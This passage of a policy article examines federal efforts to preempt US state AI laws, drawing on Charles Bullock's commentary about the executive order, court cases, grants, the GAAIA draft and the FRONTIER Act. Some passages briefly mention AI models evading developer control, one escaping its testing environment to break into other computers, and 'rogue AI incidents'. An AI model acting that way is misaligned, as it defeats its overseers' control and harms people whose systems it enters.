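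Bullock was slightly less confident in the second of his two commentaries. In *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption*, Bullock (2025) called the argument "legally meritless" as applied to the laws the draft named. In December he called it "legally dubious" as applied to the wider group of laws that supporters of preemption usually cite. He acknowledged that the task force might defeat some state law he had not read, such as one that exempted local developers, but thought it "relatively safe" to predict that the best-known frontier safety laws would survive.

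The order's other stated ground for challenging state laws was that existing federal regulations preempt some of them. Few federal regulations deal with AI, so Bullock expected "slim pickings". He said companies could bring such cases themselves, and he knew of none against the most notable state laws. The lack of lawsuits was only weak evidence that the argument would fail, because Colorado's law was not due to take effect until June 30, 2026, and companies had little reason to hurry.

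### Colorado and Minnesota in court

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued Colorado on April 9, 2026, to invalidate the state's AI law. The law would have required developers, and businesses that use AI for important decisions, to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Later that month, the Justice Department moved to join the case. According to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026), this appeared to be the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the executive order.

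Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026) explains that the Justice Department based its complaint on the Equal Protection Clause rather than on either ground the order names. The department objected that the law required companies to prevent even unintentional differences in how their products affect people of different races or sexes, while excusing some discrimination meant to promote diversity. This objection implies that a company would have to treat people differently by race or sex to even out the results.

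Bullock had written in December that he would be "somewhat surprised" if the task force found a "slam dunk" argument for broad preemption that everyone else had missed. His analysis did not cover the equal protection claim, but that claim is narrow. It could not be used against SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because those laws are about safety and transparency.

Colorado then repealed and replaced the law, according to Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*. The department's influence on that decision is hard to judge, because Governor Jared Polis and other Colorado politicians had criticized the law long before the lawsuit. The case also does not test Bullock's forecast about frontier safety laws. In March, Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) described California's and New York's frontier safety laws as the most likely first targets.

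In July, xAI sued Minnesota under the First Amendment, a ground Bullock's December commentary does not discuss. Minnesota bans websites, apps and software that let users "nudify" images of real people with AI, with penalties of up to $500,000. xAI says the law makes a company liable whenever a user manages to make such an image, even if the company forbids it and did not know. The Justice Department filed a statement on August 18. Constantin (2026) reports in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* that the department took no position on blocking the law, but argued that it went further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the industry.

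The district judge refused to block the law while the case continued. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* quotes his finding that the balance "weighs heavily in favor of the state". But a federal appeals court then temporarily blocked the law, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The temporary block does not settle whether the law is constitutional.

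Free speech claims could also threaten the transparency laws. The order told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that may compel AI companies "to disclose or report information" in violation of the First Amendment, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Issues Order Pledging to Withhold BEAD Funds*. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both require disclosure, so a compelled-speech claim would fit them better than it would fit Minnesota's ban. Bullock predicted that these laws would survive a Commerce Clause challenge, but his prediction does not cover First Amendment claims.

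In both cases xAI sued first and the Justice Department followed, which fits Bullock's remark that companies could challenge state laws without the department's help.

### Withholding grants

Bullock thought the order's threat to withhold federal grants had the most potential of any of its provisions to affect state laws. The threat mainly targets BEAD, the broadband program that the Senate had tried to use for the moratorium. In June 2025 the administration withdrew approval for everything states planned to do with BEAD money except build networks. Bullock cited an estimate that more than $21 billion of the program's $42.45 billion would end up as "non-deployment" money, which is not used to build networks. Under the order, Commerce must list "onerous" state AI laws and make states with such laws ineligible for this money "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

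The moratorium's final text had endangered the broadband money only of states that accepted new funds. The order threatens the broadband money of any state with a listed law, without a new statute to support it. Congress wrote a formula for dividing BEAD money and did not authorize Commerce to withhold it for unrelated reasons. The order claims that AI laws are related because a patchwork of them threatens broadband construction. Bullock found this "a hard argument to take seriously", since requiring AI companies to be transparent hardly affects anyone's ability to build a network.

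Courts had recently considered a similar tactic. The Department of Transportation had told states that they must help enforce federal immigration law to receive transportation grants. In November 2025 a federal district court in Rhode Island ruled that:

1. the statutes behind the grants did not authorize this condition;
2. the condition was "arbitrary and capricious", which the Administrative Procedure Act forbids;
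3. it violated the Constitution's Spending Clause, which limits the conditions attached to federal money.

In his November commentary, Bullock thought states could plausibly make all three arguments about BEAD. By December he had accounted for two obstacles in the BEAD statute. One provision, 47 U.S.C. § 1702(o), exempts BEAD decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, which undermines the "arbitrary and capricious" argument. Another, § 1702(n), lets courts in lawsuits brought under the statute overturn a decision essentially only for corruption, fraud or misconduct. States might answer that a claim that Commerce exceeded its powers is not brought "under" the statute. Courts sometimes accept that reasoning, but Bullock called it a narrow exception.

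Bullock concluded that "no one knows for sure" who would win, though states had "at least a decent chance". He also thought the threat might work even if it was illegal. A lawsuit could delay the money for years, and conservative states with small budgets and many rural residents would find it hardest to wait.

By April 2026, some Missouri lawmakers were reluctant to advance an AI bill because they feared losing $900 million, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Missouri Lawmakers Fear AI Bill Could Jeopardize Non-Deployment Funds* (2026). Commerce's list of onerous laws had been due on March 11, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026), but the department apparently missed that deadline. The list therefore probably did not exist yet when the lawmakers hesitated.

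The money was also delayed. The order gave Commerce 90 days to announce the conditions for receiving it, but on March 6 the Commerce agency that runs BEAD said it needed more time, according to Community Networks' *BEAD 'Non-Deployment' Fund Guidance A No Show, Creating More Delays*. The agency later let states spend a small part of the money on more infrastructure but gave no guidance on the rest, according to *New BEAD*, a critical post on the broadband industry blog POTs and PANs. The delay probably helps the White House, because a state has little to sue over until Commerce refuses to pay it.

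The order also told every federal agency to look for other discretionary grants it could withhold, but set no deadline for this review. The federal government gives state and local governments about a trillion dollars a year, and more than a quarter of that is discretionary. Bullock expected most of these grants to be safe, since Congress never meant them as a way to influence AI laws. But some statutes may give an agency enough discretion to refuse a grant for almost any reason.

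### A disclosure standard from the FCC

The order told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state laws, probably including SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Bullock doubted that the FCC had the authority to do this, and he was much more confident in that view than in his view of the grants. The Communications Act lets the FCC regulate telecommunications services, and AI is not one. The FCC had never claimed significant power over AI development, and he knew of no FCC power to demand reports comparable to section 705 of the Defense Production Act. The end of *Chevron* deference made a creative reading of the old statute even less likely to succeed.

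Even supporters of preemption agreed. Bullock quoted one, Lawrence Spiwak, who called the idea "a Quixotic exercise in futility". In November, Bullock had suggested a more modest reading, in which the FCC would only draft a standard for Congress to enact. That would be legal but would need a new statute.

Some industry groups had a different theory, based on section 253 of the Communications Act, which limits state rules that keep companies from offering telecommunications services. In September 2025, the FCC asked whether state AI laws might be an obstacle to building networks, as part of a broader inquiry into such obstacles. PYMNTS reports that industry groups urged the FCC to use section 253 against state AI requirements that might interfere with telecommunications. In December, the attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia replied that the question "reaches far beyond"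 the FCC's authority (State attorneys general, 2025). The signatories included the attorneys general of Tennessee and Utah, both Republican states with AI laws of their own.

Section 253 might help a phone company if a state restricted how it used AI to run its network, but it seems unlikely to excuse a frontier developer from publishing a safety protocol. Route Fifty's *FCC chair floats preempting state AI laws* (2025) reports that the Congressional Research Service found the FCC can preempt state laws on communications services only "if the FCC has regulatory jurisdiction over that service".

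After Trump signed the order, FCC Chairman Brendan Carr said, "We're going to initiate a proceeding," and added that he was open-minded about the result, according to FedScoop. The commission does not appear to have opened a proceeding.

### The FTC and "truthful outputs"

The order also told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain how its ban on deceptive business practices preempts state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs". Under this theory, Colorado's discrimination law pushes a company to distort a model's answers to avoid unequal results among groups. Because the distortion would deceive users, the state would be requiring what federal law forbids.

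Bullock called Colorado's law "a pretty bad law" but thought states would probably win this argument. The law banned only "unlawful" discrimination, so it could require a false answer only if some other valid law already did. A false answer also does not necessarily deceive anyone if the company tells users enough about how its system works. As far as Bullock could tell, the FTC had never used its ban on deception to preempt a state civil rights or consumer protection law. Under President Biden, the FTC claimed that selling racially biased algorithms could be an unfair or deceptive practice, but it did not try to preempt state laws on that basis.

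On July 1, 2026, the FTC voted 2–0 to propose a policy statement, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026). Colorado had replaced its law by then, so the commission used the new version as its main example. It argued that the new law might still make AI companies liable for discrimination by their customers, which could tempt the companies to secretly adjust a model's answers. It conceded that the FTC Act does not expressly preempt state law but argued that the act impliedly preempts state laws that conflict with it.

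The proposal also supports one of Bullock's objections. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) explains that a company can avoid liability under the proposal if it discloses prominently enough what its model is designed to do. If a company can obey Colorado's law and disclose that it is doing so, it can obey both state and federal law. The International Center for Law & Economics told the FTC that it knew of no state AI law that makes complying with both impossible.

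Arnold & Porter suggests the FTC might fall back on an obstruction argument, claiming that state pressure makes hidden distortion more likely because companies may find it hard to describe every adjustment to a model. That would justify punishing companies that hide their adjustments, but it doesn't explain why the state law must be preempted.

The proposal has free speech problems of its own. In comments opposing it, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that it would make the FTC an "arbiter of which AI outputs are sufficiently accurate" (EFF, 2026). Miller and Whitford (2026) report in *US FTC proposal to preempt state AI laws raises First Amendment concerns* that some supporters of preemption shared the speech concern or doubted that the policy would work. The FTC does not appear to have issued a final version. Even a final statement would not preempt anything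 by itself, as Bullock pointed out, though a company could cite it in court.

### The states' response

Outside Missouri, there is little sign that the order slowed states down. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, reported for the Associated Press that states were regulating AI more six months after Trump signed the order, with laws on children's use of chatbots, employers' use of AI and the prevention of AI catastrophes. Legislators had retreated from broader bills, such as those holding developers responsible for bias, but Levy attributes that to governors who vetoed or otherwise derailed the bills. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, told a roundtable that the order did not apply to states directly and that he was confident Florida would win if the Justice Department sued.

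The order also asked White House advisers to write a proposal for a federal law that would preempt state AI laws, which the order itself cannot do. Bullock thought Congress would most likely not pass such a law, because Congress rarely passes even bills that the president supports and had already failed to pass several preemption proposals backed by the White House.

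## How does Bullock think Congress should preempt state AI laws?

Bullock would ideally leave the regulation of frontier AI development mostly to the federal government, because such development is largely a matter of interstate commerce. But in his November 2025 article, *AI Federalism*, he objected to broad preemption by a Congress that had not yet decided how to regulate AI. Republicans were then trying to add a preemption provision to the annual defense bill, an attempt Bullock expected to fail. He thought a later attempt would need to include a real federal policy, because Republicans needed seven Democratic votes to overcome a Senate filibuster.

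### Four rules for a trade

Bullock proposed four rules for such a deal:

1. Congress should preempt roughly as much as it regulates.
2. It should preempt fairly narrow categories of state law that it already understands.
3. If it wants nobody to regulate something, it should decide that deliberately, for a well-defined area.
4. It should leave room for Congress and the states to keep adjusting who regulates what.

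Under the first rule, a federal law that protected AI whistleblowers and required transparency from frontier developers could displace only the sections of SB 53 on those two subjects. A larger federal program might justify displacing more, but Bullock still saw limits. Courts have read the Atomic Energy Act to preempt state laws on building and operating nuclear power plants, yet many other state laws about those plants survive. Similarly, he thought a federal frontier safety law should not displace state rules on self-driving cars.

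Bullock's model for the second rule was a proposal by Dean Ball, who wanted federal transparency duties slightly stronger than the states' own. In exchange, Congress would preempt state laws on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure and "mental health" for three years. Bullock did not say whether this was a good trade, but he thought it struck "approximately the correct balance" between the dangers of state overregulation and of premature preemption. He would have narrowed the mental health category, which he thought Ball intended to cover laws on AI therapy.

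Ball's proposal fits the second rule better than the first. A transparency law for frontier developers has little to do with algorithmic pricing, so states would lose their pricing laws without getting federal ones in return. Bullock's rules allow that only if Congress has deliberately decided that nobody should write such laws.

The fourth rule led him to favor a time limit. He thought even three years might be too long, since ChatGPT had been out for less than three years when he wrote, and suggested that two years might be short enough. He did not discuss the drawback of such a short limit. Federal agencies need time to write rules and companies need time to comply, so a two-year limit could expire soon after the federal system started working.

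### What the state laws require

California, New York and Illinois have all enacted frontier AI laws built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing an earlier version, SB 1047, as Gluck (2025), in *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart*, notes. SB 53's main requirements are that:

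- large frontier developers publish a safety framework, which explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks;
- developers publish a report on each new frontier model;
- they tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days;
- large developers regularly send the same office a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

Catastrophic risks include a model giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and evading its developer's control. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025).

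The transparency provisions of New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (AISMA) are nearly identical to California's. New York also gives its Department of Financial Services some power to write rules. Of the three states, only Illinois requires outside audits, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) points out.

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called these laws an important foundation but thought the states had little power to make companies comply *well*. He gave the example of Elon Musk's xAI, which complies with SB 53 by publishing a "barebones" framework that describes its precautions in general terms, even though Musk often warns that superintelligence could end humanity. California has no realistic way to demand the detail that xAI's competitors provide. Bullock still approved of the law's light-touch approach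 and treated this limitation as one of its drawbacks.

New York could in theory use its rulemaking power to impose stricter requirements on AI developers. Bullock doubted that a state financial regulator could supervise California software companies as rigorously as the federal government could, partly for constitutional reasons. This is compatible with his earlier prediction that the RAISE Act would survive a Commerce Clause challenge, because the act costs companies little as written, while strict New York rules for out-of-state developers would be easier to challenge.

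Bullock thought Illinois's audit provisions were well designed but that the state could not run the auditing system they depend on. AISMA requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and auditors to be competent, but it gives no agency explicit power to define these requirements. The companies also pay their own auditors. Bullock expected auditors to compete for business by being lenient, eventually leaving only the uncertain threat of lawsuits to discourage companies from hiring auditors who would approve anything.

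In October 2026 LawAI published a commentary by Bullock recommending amendments to California's incident reporting provisions. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025), those provisions count a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. This leaves a gap, because a developer might not have to report a model that escaped its testing environment and broke into another company's computers.

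### What Bullock liked about GAAIA

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (GAAIA). Bullock thought it contained the best federal framework for frontier AI proposed so far. He describes himself as "an AI safety guy" and assessed only the sections on catastrophic risk, not those on education, jobs and research.

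The draft copies some of SB 53's transparency provisions almost word for word. It also lets the Commerce Department set the "form, manner, and minimum quality" of the documents that companies publish, so Commerce could reject a framework as thin as xAI's. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small Commerce body that tests AI models and sets voluntary standards, would become a regulator with $100 million a year in funding. It would license auditors, write rules on their conflicts of interest, and revoke bad auditors' licenses.

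This would reduce but not eliminate the problem Bullock saw in Illinois, because companies would still choose their auditors. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office says the draft also makes auditors immune from claims over losses caused by models they have audited. An auditor's main risk would therefore be losing its license, so the system would depend on CAISI's willingness to revoke licenses.

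Bullock also valued the draft as a way to build federal expertise, which he and Christoph Winter had argued for in their essay *AI Governance Needs Radical Optionality*. As Bullock summarized the argument, AI could create extremely serious national security problems within ten years, and possibly within two. The country might then need heavy regulation, which only the federal government has the resources and constitutional authority to carry out. An agency cannot acquire the expertise for this in a few months, so the government should start now, before anyone knows how much regulation will be needed. Bullock saw the Fable 5 export-control order as an example of what happens when officials have to improvise.

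This is a good argument for funding CAISI but not for preemption, since Congress could build up the agency and leave state laws alone. Preemption is only a concession to win Republican votes. The argument also assumes that officials will use their new powers. Bullock admitted that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns, but thought that having the powers in law would still help if the political mood changed.

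### The gaps he found

One gap was whistleblower protection. In comments to a California working group (*Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*), Bullock and Arnold (2025) had already called such protections "light-touch, innovation-friendly interventions" that help the government learn about risks. GAAIA would protect employees only when they report a violation of federal law. Bullock preferred Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which also covers reports to the government about a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. This matters because a company can develop a dangerous model without breaking any law.

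Bullock thought GAAIA's whistleblower protection added little because state laws, including California's, already cover employees who report lawbreaking. He may have slightly understated its value, since the draft would entitle employees in every state to reinstatement and double back pay. But it would not protect an employee who reported conduct that was dangerous but legal.

The other gap was that the draft let CAISI penalize a company for failing to hire an auditor or for withholding records, but did not clearly require the company to fix problems the auditor found. CAISI might try to impose that duty by regulation, but Bullock wanted Congress to write it into the statute because courts have become skeptical of agencies that read their powers broadly. Trahan's office had signaled that it might fix both gaps.

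### How many state laws would GAAIA cancel?

Despite his praise, Bullock judged the draft "net-negative" because of its preemption section, which would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Development covers what a developer does before deploying a model, such as choosing training objectives, training and fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States could still enforce generally applicable laws and laws on "post-deployment activities".

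Some commentators thought this would displace only the three frontier safety laws. Bullock would have considered that a very reasonable compromise, but he doubted that courts would read "specifically regulating" so narrowly. No existing preemption statute uses that phrase. It is narrower than "relating to", which would cover any law with a connection to AI. But he thought it broader than "expressly regulates", the wording of the federal law on junk email, which preempts a state law only if the state law names the forbidden subject.

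He expected courts to consider a state law's effects as well as its wording. *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012) concerned a California ban on selling certain pork. Federal law stopped states from adding their own rules for slaughterhouses, and the Supreme Court held that it preempted the ban because the ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses". By this reasoning, GAAIA would preempt a state law on chatbots if a company could realistically comply only by changing how it trains its model.

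Bullock concluded that the draft would "almost certainly" preempt several other laws, including Texas's TRAIGA. Among other things, TRAIGA forbids developing an AI system with the intent to produce illegal deepfakes.

*A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, an essay in the newsletter *Out of Control*, disputes this. Bullock repeatedly wrote that GAAIA preempts laws on "AI development", leaving out the word "model". The draft covers only the development of AI models, which it defines as sets of numerical weights. Only a few companies build frontier models, while huge numbers of people and companies build systems that use them. The draft also expressly preserves state laws on the use or distribution of any AI "system, product, or service" that incorporates a model.

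Two imaginary companies show what difference the word makes in Texas:

1. The first company takes an existing model and builds an app around it for making illegal deepfakes. It trains nothing. Under GAAIA it has not developed a model, so Texas can still punish it.
2. The second company fine-tunes a model to make the same deepfakes, then releases it in an app. Fine-tuning is development under GAAIA. On Bullock's functional reading, TRAIGA restricts how this company may train its model, so the company could argue that GAAIA preempts the Texas law.
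3. Texas would reply that GAAIA preserves laws on activities after a model's deployment, and that its attorney general cannot seek civil penalties until a system has been deployed.

The essay goes too far in concluding from this last point that TRAIGA cannot be enforced against model development at all. The Texas provision limits *when* the state may sue, but once the app is released, Texas could still punish the company for developing it with a forbidden purpose.

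Even so, the draft's text supports the essay's view of TRAIGA as a whole. The Texas ban applies whether or not a company trains anything, so it is hard to argue that the ban "specifically" regulates model development. Bullock's "almost certainly" is too strong. The second company might have a defense, but a court would probably be reluctant to punish the first company and excuse the second.

The essay is also persuasive about chatbot laws. Bullock had said only that GAAIA might preempt laws like Idaho's, which requires chatbot operators to protect children and respond to users who may be suicidal. Operators can do both with filters, account settings and human review, without retraining the model.

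But Bullock's main objection does not depend on Texas or Idaho. The essay concedes that GAAIA would probably preempt the parts of California's AB 2013 that make developers document their training data. GAAIA imposes no equivalent duty on developers. It only requires a federal agency to design a template for documenting models, as a pilot program. So even on the narrower reading, the draft breaks Bullock's first rule by preempting a kind of state law without replacing it.

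Bullock was more worried about laws that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029. He saw the existing laws as a first step and expected states to do more as AI became more capable and its risks became harder to deny. Events in California soon gave this expectation some support. In September 2026, amid alarm about rogue AI incidents, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans that revived parts of SB 1047, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

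Bullock feared that GAAIA might lock in an inadequate 2026 framework "indefinitely". But the preemption would end after three years unless Congress renewed it, and DLA Piper notes that the federal transparency and audit duties would expire then too. That gives Congress a reason to revisit the framework, although it could simply extend both the preemption and the duties.

### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23, Obernolte, Trahan and four other members introduced the frontier safety part of GAAIA as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It differs from the draft in several ways that matter to Bullock's argument:

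| | GAAIA draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| State laws preempted | Laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models | "New substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: catastrophic risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting |
| State laws protecting children | No separate exemption | Exempt |
| Length of preemption | Three years | No end date |
| Federal whistleblower protection | For reporting violations of federal law | None |
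| Emergency power to stop a model | None | Yes, for an imminent catastrophic risk |

The bill nearly meets Bullock's first two rules. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says that the bill's preemption "matches" the functions it would regulate and is aimed at laws like SB 53, the RAISE Act and AISMA. TRAIGA and most of AB 2013 would probably survive, because they don't address any of the three areas. Exempting laws that protect children also deals with one of Bullock's political objections, that GAAIA would cancel popular child safety laws and offer nothing in return.

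The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would stop states from requiring any AI developer to report "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", but the federal reporting duty covers only developers of frontier models. A smaller company might therefore not have to report to anyone.

The word "new" could also cause confusion. Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* says the bill would take precedence over "new state laws", which might suggest that it would not preempt older ones. But Trahan's summary names three existing laws as targets. The preemption section does not explain whether "new" means later than the bill or additional to what it requires, so a court might have to decide.

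The bill's preemption has no end date, so it clearly fails Bullock's test for duration. He wanted a limit of about two years even for narrow categories. If the federal audits turned out to be weak, states could not require better ones until Congress changed the law.

The bill also drops GAAIA's whistleblower protections instead of strengthening them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticized this. State whistleblower laws would probably survive because they fall outside the three areas, but employees in states without good protections would get no new protection.

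The bill's audit requirements go further than the draft's. The largest developers would have 14 days to tell their auditor how they will respond to its recommendations. The auditor would give an opinion on whether the response is adequate, and the developer would have to include that opinion in a report to the Commerce Department. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the commerce secretary could suspend it. The first suspension order could last at most 45 days, and the developer could demand a hearing.

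This emergency power would be the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. It would replace some of the improvised action that Bullock criticized in the Fable 5 case. But officials could still try to use export controls if they gave a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign military.

Bullock does not appear to have published an assessment of the bill. The bill was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It does not appear to have become law by early December 2026, so the three state laws still stand.
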